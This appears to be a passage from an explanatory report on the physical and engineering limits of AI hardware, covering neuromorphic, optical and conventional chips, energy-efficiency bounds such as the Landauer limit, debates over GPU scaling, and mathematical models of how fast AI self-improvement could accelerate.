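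The special model averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for the 500-million-weight transformer in the table. Abreu and colleagues expect that better training would close much of the 11.5-point gap.

Their experiment also shows that a system can use far more energy than estimated. They estimated 0.059 joules per token based on one chip, but the 24 chips used seven times as much, partly because of communication between the chips.

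A GPU does better when it has plenty of parallel work. While processing a 16,000-token prompt with the special model, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for the Loihi chips, and was almost 13 times as fast.

SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester that simulates neurons in software on 152 small processors, shows the same pattern. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) measured a large matrix multiplication from a language model. It took SpiNNaker2 24.5 milliseconds and 17.1 millijoules, and an A100 0.034 milliseconds and 4.2 millijoules. Most of SpiNNaker2's time went to moving data to and from external memory. But on a small language model whose neurons communicate only when their values change enough, SpiNNaker2 used 65 millijoules per run and the A100 used 1,190, although SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long.

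Dense transformers give neuromorphic chips little to skip, because most of the values passed between layers aren't zero. Turning those values into spikes doesn't necessarily help. If a neuron fires in 30% of time steps and each value needs four steps, the chip does an average of 1.2 additions per weight instead of one multiply-accumulate. An addition uses less energy, but the chip still has to look up the weight for each one.

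Researchers have nevertheless converted several language models to spiking networks. They usually calculate energy use by counting operations, and some of the savings come with a large loss of quality. In *SpikingMamba* (2025), a model with 1.3 billion weights used 9.9 times less energy than the original, but its perplexity rose from 10.4 to 31.7. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) A richer spike code gave a perplexity of 15.8 but cut energy use by a factor of only 4.7. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) converted versions of GPT-2 and found that quality fell too far in models with more than 300 million weights.

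*Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a spiking model with 1 billion weights used 17% as much energy as a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and scored 43.6%, compared with Qwen's 44.3%. These scores seem to be averages over three tests on which random guessing would get about 42%, so they are weak evidence that the spiking model is as good.

The best result comes from *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which converted a Qwen transformer with 4 billion weights into a 5-billion-weight model whose attention needs less computation. The converted model kept more than 95% of the original's performance on general tests, and using spikes lowered performance by another 0.69%. In a simulated neuromorphic chip, spikes cut power by 46.5% compared with ordinary 8-bit numbers. The model's reported speed gains, including a tenfold gain in processing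 very long prompts, come from the new attention method running on ordinary GPUs.

Pan and colleagues also trained the model on GPUs. They write that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, because each neuron's state depends on its previous state and a spike carries little information. Their neurons pass whole numbers during training, which become spikes only when the finished model runs. An earlier SpikingBrain model with 76 billion weights was also trained on GPUs, which were made by the Chinese company MetaX, according to *SpikingBrain* (2025).

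Neuromorphic chips can train small networks themselves. In one such test, SpiNNaker2 used 31% as much energy per training step as a consumer GPU. No comparable result exists for a large language model.

### Computing with light

An optical chip can represent each input as the brightness of a beam. The beam passes through a device that transmits a fraction set by the weight, and a photodetector adds up the light from many beams. Many designs use microrings, tiny loops of silicon that each act on one colour, so beams of different colours can share a channel. These circuits do the multiplication itself, unlike the optical links between digital chips, which carry data.

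Light crosses a centimetre of such an optical chip in about 0.13 nanoseconds, while a signal takes at least 1.6 nanoseconds to travel the same distance through the copper wire with repeaters described earlier. *Green Light* (2026), which models six optical designs for transformers, lists high bandwidth, low latency and low energy per operation as the advantages of optical chips.

Storage is a fundamental weakness of optical chips, because they have no practical way to keep billions of numbers as light. The devices that apply the weights are also large. If each occupied a 20-micrometre square, DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights would cover about 15 square metres. An optical chip therefore has to load weights in small groups from electronic memory and convert each one into a setting for a device.

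Low-energy optical arithmetic can't reduce the energy needed to read a model's weights. For a single user of Llama 3 70B on A100s, reading the weights takes about 150 times as much energy as computing with them, so even arithmetic that used no energy would save less than 1% of the combined total. With 128 users it would save up to 46%, minus the energy used for conversion.

Converting between analog and digital signals is also a problem for optical processors. *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that converters take up more than half the area of Lightening-Transformer, a leading optical design. The paper proposes a design that uses small 4-bit converters for the 85% of signals that don't need more precision, which gives 9.8 times the performance for the same area. In *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), an optical design for analysing images, analog-to-digital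 converters use most of the energy even though light does the main calculations.

There is little evidence on language models. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) notes that most demonstrations use small image classifiers and that only a handful of papers analyse large language models. Training needs more conversion and storage than inference, because the chip must keep each layer's results for the backward pass and change its weights after every step. Researchers have trained very small optical networks, but not a large language model.

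### Bad physics or bad luck?

Unconventional chips' small role in AI may be due to their physical weaknesses, or to researchers having chosen algorithms that suit GPUs. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. The main method for training neural networks was well known by the late 1980s, but neural networks took off only around 2012, when researchers ran them on GPUs developed for video games.

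Chen and colleagues similarly complain that "today's algorithms are designed around yesterday's systems". This explanation fits spiking chips best. A model designed for them has to train on GPUs, which handle spiking neurons badly, so nobody knows how good such a model could be at full scale. Scholze and colleagues point out that some newer designs, such as models with very many small experts, already resemble neuromorphic computing. The flash chips also did much better with a diffusion model than with an ordinary one.

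But a new algorithm can't make SRAM denser or give an optical chip its own memory. Digital chips also benefit from many of the same ideas. Mixtures of experts skip most of a model's weights, and IBM's NorthPole stores weights inside each core. NorthPole used a seventeenth as much energy per token as Loihi 2 while running a model eight times as large, though it served many users at once. The hardware lottery probably explains much of why spiking chips lag, some of why analog chips do, and little of why optical chips do.

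Even if analog or optical chips overcame these problems, they would save more energy than time. For DeepSeek-V3 on 72 GPUs with the fast all-reduce, making every multiplication and every read of the weights instantaneous would raise the speed by only 22%, from 2,800 to 3,400 tokens per second, because the GPUs would still have to wait for messages. A larger gain would require fitting the model onto fewer chips, so that fewer messages travel between them.

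## How much can chips still improve before they reach physical limits?

Analog, spiking and optical chips are still mostly experimental, so further gains in AI hardware will mainly have to come from ordinary digital chips. These have improved for sixty years because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. This forecast, known as Moore's law, is only about the number of transistors, but for a long time smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy.

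### The end of Dennard scaling

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained the connection in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its size and lowers the voltage by the same factor:

- twice as many transistors fit into the same area;
- each can switch about 1.4 times as fast;
- the capacitance C falls to 0.7 and the voltage V to 0.7, so the energy of a switch, C · V², falls to 0.34.

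That area then uses 2 × 1.4 × 0.34 ≈ 0.95 times as much power as before, so the chip does almost three times as much work without getting hotter.

This stopped working around 2005, when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much. If the voltage stays the same, the energy of a switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, and the same area produces twice as much heat. Chip designers responded by holding clock speeds nearly constant and using the extra transistors for more parallel work.

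Voltage can't fall much further because transistors leak. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at very low voltages there is little difference between its on and off currents. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, at which the on current would be only four times the off current. It also cites an estimate of 0.5 volts for the practical minimum, made up of 0.2 volts to limit leakage and 0.3 volts to deliver enough current. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, so going down to 0.5 would only halve the energy a transistor uses to switch.

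Energy efficiency has kept improving, but more slowly. The number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that.

### Smaller steps, and almost none for SRAM

The density of transistors now grows slowly too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in late 2025. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* with earlier ones for N2. (Names like "2 nanometres" no longer describe the size of any part of the transistor.)

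| Process | Compared with | Production | Density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 2025 | +15% | −25 to −30% |
| A16 | N2P, an improved N2 | 2027 | +7 to +10% | −15 to −20% |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | +20% | −25 to −30% |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | +6%, logic only | not given |

Density grows 20% in a little under three years, and at that rate it takes about ten years to double. Energy per operation falls 25 to 30% over the same period, so it halves in five to seven years.

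SRAM has barely shrunk. SemiWiki gives the area of an SRAM cell, which stores one bit, as 0.027 square micrometres in TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 0.021 in both its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes.

Published figures for the size of an SRAM cell on TSMC's N2 process differ. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives about 0.0175 square micrometres, which would be a real reduction from the earlier 0.021. LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, still gives 0.021, based on a more detailed presentation by TSMC. Both report a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre for a complete memory, and LaPedus puts the gain over the previous process at 10%.

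The larger cell, at 0.021 square micrometres, is more likely. A complete memory also contains circuits for reading and writing, and LaPedus reports that TSMC reduced these in N2 to make room for more cells. Cells of that size would fill about 80% of the memory's area, up from about two-thirds at 7 nanometres. One would get the smaller figure by assuming that the share had stayed at two-thirds. Increasing the share can't keep improving density for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

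Intel's competing 18A process also has an SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. At N2's density, the largest chip a manufacturer can print in one piece would hold about 4 gigabytes if it contained only SRAM. Smaller transistors are therefore unlikely to help SRAM-only chips like Groq's much.

### Which gains can be repeated?

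AI chips have improved much faster than transistors. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit FLOPs per second. The B200, from 2024, does about 9,000 trillion 4-bit FLOPs per second, or 4.5 times as many. Using half as many bits accounts for a factor of 2, and using two large pieces of silicon instead of one accounts for another factor of 2. That leaves a factor of only 1.1 for everything else. The two chips use versions of the same manufacturing process, so smaller transistors contributed almost nothing.

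The B200 also uses more power, about 1,000 watts compared with 700. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, so that none of the gain comes from lower precision, the B200 does about 1.6 times as many operations per joule.

| Source of gains | Can it be repeated? |
|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | Yes, in small steps every two or three years |
| Fewer bits per number | Once or twice more at most |
| Specialization | Until the overhead is gone, perhaps a factor of 10 |
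| Packaging | Yes, but each step needs more silicon, power and cooling |

AI training has gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that its 4-bit format, NVFP4, trains Llama 3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast as an 8-bit format and triples the peak speed of running a model. Converting an already trained DeepSeek-R1 to 4 bits changed its test scores by about 1%. But the details of the format matter more at this precision. In one training run, a model using a competing 4-bit format needed 36% more text to reach the same quality. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1, and numbers that short can represent so few values that a model would probably need extra weights to compensate.

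Specialization removes circuits that don't do useful arithmetic. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it does per clock cycle and get 148,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, it uses about ten times that many transistors per operation. Some of the extra transistors provide memory and control that a programmable chip needs. Taalas's hardwired chips remove much of this circuitry, but each can run only one model.

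Packaging shortens the distance to other chips and memory but does little to reduce the energy used for arithmetic. A package with four times as much silicon uses close to four times the power if all of it runs at the same speed.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost, whatever the computer is made of.

1. Before erasure, a bit can be either 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so the number of possible states has halved.
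2. Entropy is k · ln(number of states), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The bit's entropy therefore falls by k · ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k · ln 2. At temperature T, this takes heat of at least

E = k · T · ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one joule could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

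According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, switching a logic gate on a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a bit stored with energy at the Landauer limit would constantly flip at random. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times that much energy.

### A 200-fold gain for conventional chips

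Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI, used this limit to estimate how efficient CMOS chips could become. CMOS is the transistor technology in practically all digital chips. Their formula adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q · N + c · L · N · V²

They chose wide ranges for a 4-bit operation on an ideal chip:

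| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, switches (and wires) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| c, wire capacitance per millimetre | 0.02 picofarads | 0.2 picofarads |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| V, voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The lowest number of switches comes from a published 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch in each operation. The highest number allows for control circuits. The highest capacitance is today's value, which hasn't changed noticeably since 2007.

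Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The uncertainty is a factor of 5 in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

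The B200 has already achieved part of the possible improvement. It is about 130 times below the limit in 16-bit arithmetic, but more than 500 times below it in 4-bit arithmetic, because using fewer bits saves much less energy on real chips than the square rule implies.

A 207-fold gain takes about 21 years at one doubling every 2.7 years. At the rate that TSMC's new processes save energy, without better designs, it would take 40 to 50 years.

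The estimate counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the much larger amount of energy needed to fetch data from HBM. In the earlier example of 128 users sharing Llama 3 70B on A100s, making the arithmetic 200 times as efficient would cut the energy of each step from 27.2 joules to 14.8, only a 1.8-fold gain, because reading the weights would take as much energy as before. To get close to a 200-fold gain, engineers would have to make memory far more efficient too.

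Chips can become cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If manufacturers could make the same chip for a tenth of the price, a given budget would buy several times as much computation before electricity became the main expense.

### Is there room for a millionfold gain?

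Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, look beyond conventional chips. The note, from the research organisation Forethought, takes over the 200-fold figure, or about two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), for the present technology. It then estimates how far chips could go if they approached the Landauer limit:

1. One joule can erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits.
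2. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Adding a little for intermediate results makes 10.
3. The limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Today's chips reach about 10¹³, so they could improve about 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The second step is too optimistic for any circuit that resembles today's. Ten erasures is roughly the difference between the number of bits that enter the operation and the number that leave it. An ordinary circuit also produces many intermediate values and dissipates the energy that represents each one. Ho and colleagues assume 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation, which becomes 120 to 12,000 for an 8-bit one under the square rule.

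| Assumption for an 8-bit operation | Possible gain over 10¹³ per joule |
|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3,000,000 times |
| 120 switches at the Landauer limit | 250,000 times |
| 12,000 switches at the Landauer limit | 2,500 times |
| 120 switches at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, for reliability | 28,000 times |
| 12,000 switches at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 280 times |

A circuit that erases only 10 bits per operation would have to undo its intermediate steps instead of discarding them, which is a form of reversible computing. Without reversible computing, the range is more like two and a half to five and a half orders of magnitude.

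A fully reversible computer erases nothing until the end of a computation, so the Landauer limit hardly restricts it. Such computers are possible in principle, but they have to keep or undo every intermediate result, which takes extra circuits and time. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, one of the few researchers in the field, says the best designs will have to balance this overhead against the energy saved. Nobody knows how well reversible computing could work, because it has received so little funding. Frank estimates the total at tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

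The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an even more remote limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts how fast a system with a given energy can change from one state to another. A computer that used all the energy in one kilogram of matter (E = mc²) could do at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so the limit has little relevance to chips.

Davidson and colleagues estimate larger gains from making more chips than from making better ones. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when they wrote. They think this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold, which together give about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add nine more. They estimate the room for better software at about 13 orders of magnitude, on much weaker evidence. All of these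 are limits on how far progress could go, not estimates of its speed.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

The writer and programmer Jacob Cannell thinks there is far less room than this. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that the human brain, which runs on about 10 watts, is already close to the best physics allows for its kind of computer. If the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be, as Eliezer Yudkowsky had roughly claimed, hardware could improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might bring those gains quickly. If Cannell is right, AI will need most of the possible hardware gains just to match the brain.

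His argument has four main steps:

1. Reliable bits need far more than the Landauer minimum of 0.018 electronvolts. At 0.1 electronvolts, heat still causes frequent errors, and a reliable bit takes about 1. (One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.)
2. A wire is a chain of tiny parts, each about a nanometre long, and every part uses up this energy when it passes on a bit. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which matches the wires on real chips.
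3. At this rate, the brain's wiring would need 0.1 to 1 watts. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, would need about as much to do the equivalent of 8-bit multiplications. The brain is therefore within a factor of 10 or so of the limit.
4. GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of theirs.

Cannell also uses this to explain why brains are slow. Running a brain-like machine a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster would take 10 megawatts.

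*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* concludes that AI is unlikely to become many orders of magnitude more capable within days, because new chips take months or years to arrive, the technology is approaching its limits, and an AI couldn't quickly get hold of enough existing chips. It counts fewer than a million suitable GPUs in the world, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOP per day. Those figures are out of date, since a single one-gigawatt data centre running at full speed can now do about three times as much.

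### The energy of moving a bit

The physics drew the strongest objections. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that storing a bit reliably takes a lot of energy, but a suitable device could recover most of it when erasing the bit. Only k · T · ln 2 has to turn into heat. An 8-bit digital multiplication would then need less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's estimate of about 6,000 for an analog one.

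DaemonicSigil also argued that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which turn all of each bit's energy into heat. He said that low-loss links, such as optical ones, are too bulky to replace the short wires on a chip.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disputed the limit even for ordinary wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises slowly enough, it rises along the whole wire at once, so no part of the wire copies a bit from its neighbour. He estimated that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise, but chips use about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch. Energy grows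 with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly half a million times as much energy as a 0.7-millivolt signal would need.

Engineers could close this gap with a switch that works at a much lower voltage or with a tiny voltage converter at each transistor. Byrnes lists several candidates, including switches in which a tiny lever closes the contact. Some exist as laboratory prototypes, but he doubts they will reach commercial chips soon.

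Byrnes's explanation and Cannell's both give about the right energy for the wires on today's chips, so measuring those wires can't decide between them. A thick cable can. At the suggestion of Ege Erdil, who also worked on the CMOS estimate, an entrant in a contest on Cannell's claims calculated the losses in 100 metres of coaxial cable. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts on the way, and the cable could carry up to 160 gigabits per second:

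0.906 / (160 × 10⁹ × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

That is almost 200 times below Cannell's lowest figure for a wire. Such a cable is centimetres thick and would never fit on a chip, but a fundamental limit would apply to it too. The contest's organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had been sympathetic to Cannell but became much more sceptical. He thought the model of the wire as a chain of parts was probably invalid.

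The way synapses work is another reason to doubt that the brain is near physical limits. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), one critic pointed out that a single signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell replied that an analog signal needs many particles to be precise. The physicist David Wolpert expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

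Cannell's claim about fundamental limits therefore looks wrong, but his practical claim about GPUs holds up better. A remaining gain of 10 to 100 times is only a little below the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found using a different method. Larger gains would need a different kind of switch or circuit, which engineers would have to develop and then manufacture by the billion.

Even so, efficiency doesn't set a ceiling on how capable an AI can be. Another critic in the same discussion noted that electricity for a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain to do the same work would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour. Cannell answered that all the power the world generates could run only about 250 million such machines, but that would still be a very large number of researchers.

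### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the practical limits are much closer. In December 2025, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and would no longer improve meaningfully. Since then, he argues, NVIDIA has relied on features it can add only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, HBM, hardware that copies data in the background, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. His research on storing models in fewer bits suggests that 4 bits is about the best compromise, so going lower would save memory but make something else worse.

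Dettmers also argues that more arithmetic is useless without enough memory to supply it with data. Better racks and data centres can still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He thinks each further improvement in AI takes exponentially more resources and that chips no longer offset this by getting cheaper, so he predicted that scaling would last one or two more years.

Dan Fu, who researches GPU software at the University of California, San Diego, and Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that running a model often uses less than 10%. He also argued that existing models didn't yet show what the newest hardware could do, because labs had trained them on older chips and hadn't yet used the largest new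 clusters. The two repeated their positions in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

There is good evidence that software can get much more out of a chip. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that engineers made DeepSeek-V4-Pro run 110 times as fast on AMD's MI355X in 26 days. However, their first version generated only 20 tokens per second on each GPU, and few systems in regular use are that slow.

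The gains Fu describes are also limited. A run at 20% utilization can gain at most a factor of 5 from better software, and some large runs already reach 40 to 70%. In decoding, utilization is often low because the chip is waiting for data from memory, which better software can only partly fix. Doubling utilization to 40% and switching from 8 bits to 4 would make training about 3.8 times as fast, but a lab can do that only once.

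GPU prices can be used to test Dettmers's claim about 2018. NVIDIA's leading GPU that year, the V100, did 125 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second and cost roughly $10,000. In 2023, the H100 did 989 trillion and cost about $30,000.

| | V100 | H100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOPs per second per dollar | 12.5 billion | 33 billion | 2.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 90 MB per second | 112 MB per second | 1.2 times |

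Dettmers is wrong about arithmetic, because both chips have matrix units and HBM and the comparison leaves out lower precision. He is nearly right about memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic for running a model.

NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin GPU reads about 20 terabytes per second from its HBM, six times as much as the H100 did four years earlier. That is a large improvement for anyone waiting for an answer, but NVIDIA achieved it with more and faster memory connections, and HBM bandwidth has been getting more expensive.

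Rack-level gains, which Dettmers expected to run out by 2027, have not run out yet either. NVIDIA has announced a 576-GPU system that it has not yet released, and optical switches could speed up very large systems further. AI models have also kept improving rapidly in 2026, partly through better software.

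## How short can one round of AI self-improvement become?

Physical limits may still allow chips to become hundreds of times more efficient, but they don't determine how soon that happens. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, the pace of progress depends on how much better each round makes the AI and how long each round takes.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In passages from organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.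 He expected its circuits to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's, but thought it would still need to do a huge number of things in parallel.

Good's argument leaves open how long each new design takes. If every machine needed ten years to design and build its successor, the explosion would be slow.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research began, worked out a timetable in 1985. A simplified version of his model starts with computers that double in speed every two years. Once AI does all the research behind this, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long:

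2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An infinite number of doublings fits into four years. The point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite is called a singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real machine to become infinitely capable, so the singularity mainly shows that the model must stop being accurate before that date.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote about the cost of computing instead of its speed. In his equations, c is the size of the computer science community, including AIs, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers:

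dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In Solomonoff's model, money adds AI researchers to the community, and a larger community lowers the cost of computing faster. He assumed that the original community would halve this cost every four years and that one twice as large would do so every two years. With any positive level of yearly spending, the community becomes infinite within a finite time. This takes 4.6 years if one year's spending would at first buy as many AI researchers as there are human ones, 11 years at a tenth of that spending, and 21.5 years at a hundredth.

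Solomonoff saw the continued fall in costs as the critical assumption, because past declines had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still expected at least 100-fold growth in the 11-year case. But his equations leave out the time needed to build hardware, so in them a cheaper computer increases the number of researchers as soon as someone thinks of it.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how strong the feedback between knowledge and computing power must be to produce a singularity. He assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate that depends on their total computing power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If computing power rises with the square of knowledge, because each computer improves and the number of computers grows too, the model reaches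 a singularity.

Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the gap between these cases is narrow. In the table, x starts at 1.

| Growth rate of x | Result |
|---|---|
| x | Exponential growth |
| x · (1 + log x) | Double exponential growth, but no singularity |
| x · (1 + log x)² | Singularity after 1 unit of time |
| x^1.01 | Singularity after 100 units of time |

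In double exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. If x grows at a rate proportional to any power of x above 1, it eventually reaches a singularity, so almost all faster-than-exponential growth in models of this kind ends in one.

### Ord's generation time

This changes once a round takes time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. In the model of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, capability rises in steps, like a staircase. If A_n is the AI's capability after n rounds and T_n is the length of round n, then

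A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

t_n = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n

Here f(A_n) is the gain from the next round and t_n is the date on which round n ends. Ord calls this a time-embedded difference equation, because it places separate steps in continuous time. He proves that capability becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

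Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement carry capability past every level by a certain date if their total length is finite and their total gain is infinite. Both conditions are necessary. If the total length is infinite, only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the total gain is finite, capability stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

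Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other:

| Length of round n | Effect of round n | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds e^A to capability A | No |
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | Yes |
| 1/2^n | Adds 1 | Yes |
| 1/2^n | Adds 1/2^n | No |

If the nth round of self-improvement takes 1/n units of time, the first million rounds take about 14 units, but the total grows without limit as the rounds continue. Shortening the rounds slightly faster, to 1/n^1.01 units, lets infinitely many finish in about 101 units. This small difference in how quickly the rounds shorten matters more than the enormous difference in gains.

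Ord thinks that real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. If no round can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, which rules out a singularity. It doesn't rule out very fast growth:

| Length of a round | Growth per year if each round doubles capability | Growth per year if each round adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 1.2-fold |
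| 1 month | About 4,000-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 1 week | 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold | 142-fold |

Suppose the first round takes six months, every round doubles capability, and each round is 10% shorter than the last. If rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many fit into 60 months, and capability becomes infinite. If no round can be shorter than one month, the first 17 rounds are unaffected. They take 50 months and raise capability about 131,000-fold. Capability then doubles every month and reaches about 134 million times its starting level at month 60.

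If each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, and settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth would then level off as capability approaches some ceiling.

Growth can also keep accelerating when rounds stay the same length, if the gains get larger. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a continuous model in which better software adds to the research effort only after a fixed delay, and proves that any such delay prevents a singularity. With a three-month delay and one set of plausible parameters, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Once capability has grown a millionfold, it would take roughly another 6.4 months to reach a trillionfold. With no delay, a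 similar calculation gives a singularity after about 17 months. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

Their proof doesn't cover a system with a second feedback loop that acts instantly. Ord's model suggests that this exception matters little in practice, since even the shortest loop takes some time.

Whether progress reaches a singularity also depends on how it is measured. One measure is the average number of tasks an AI completes before it makes a mistake. This is about 100 if the AI fails at 1% of tasks, about 1,000 if it fails at 0.1%, and infinite if it never fails. The measure would then reach a singularity even though the AI's success rate had only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord warns that the same could happen with measures based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete.

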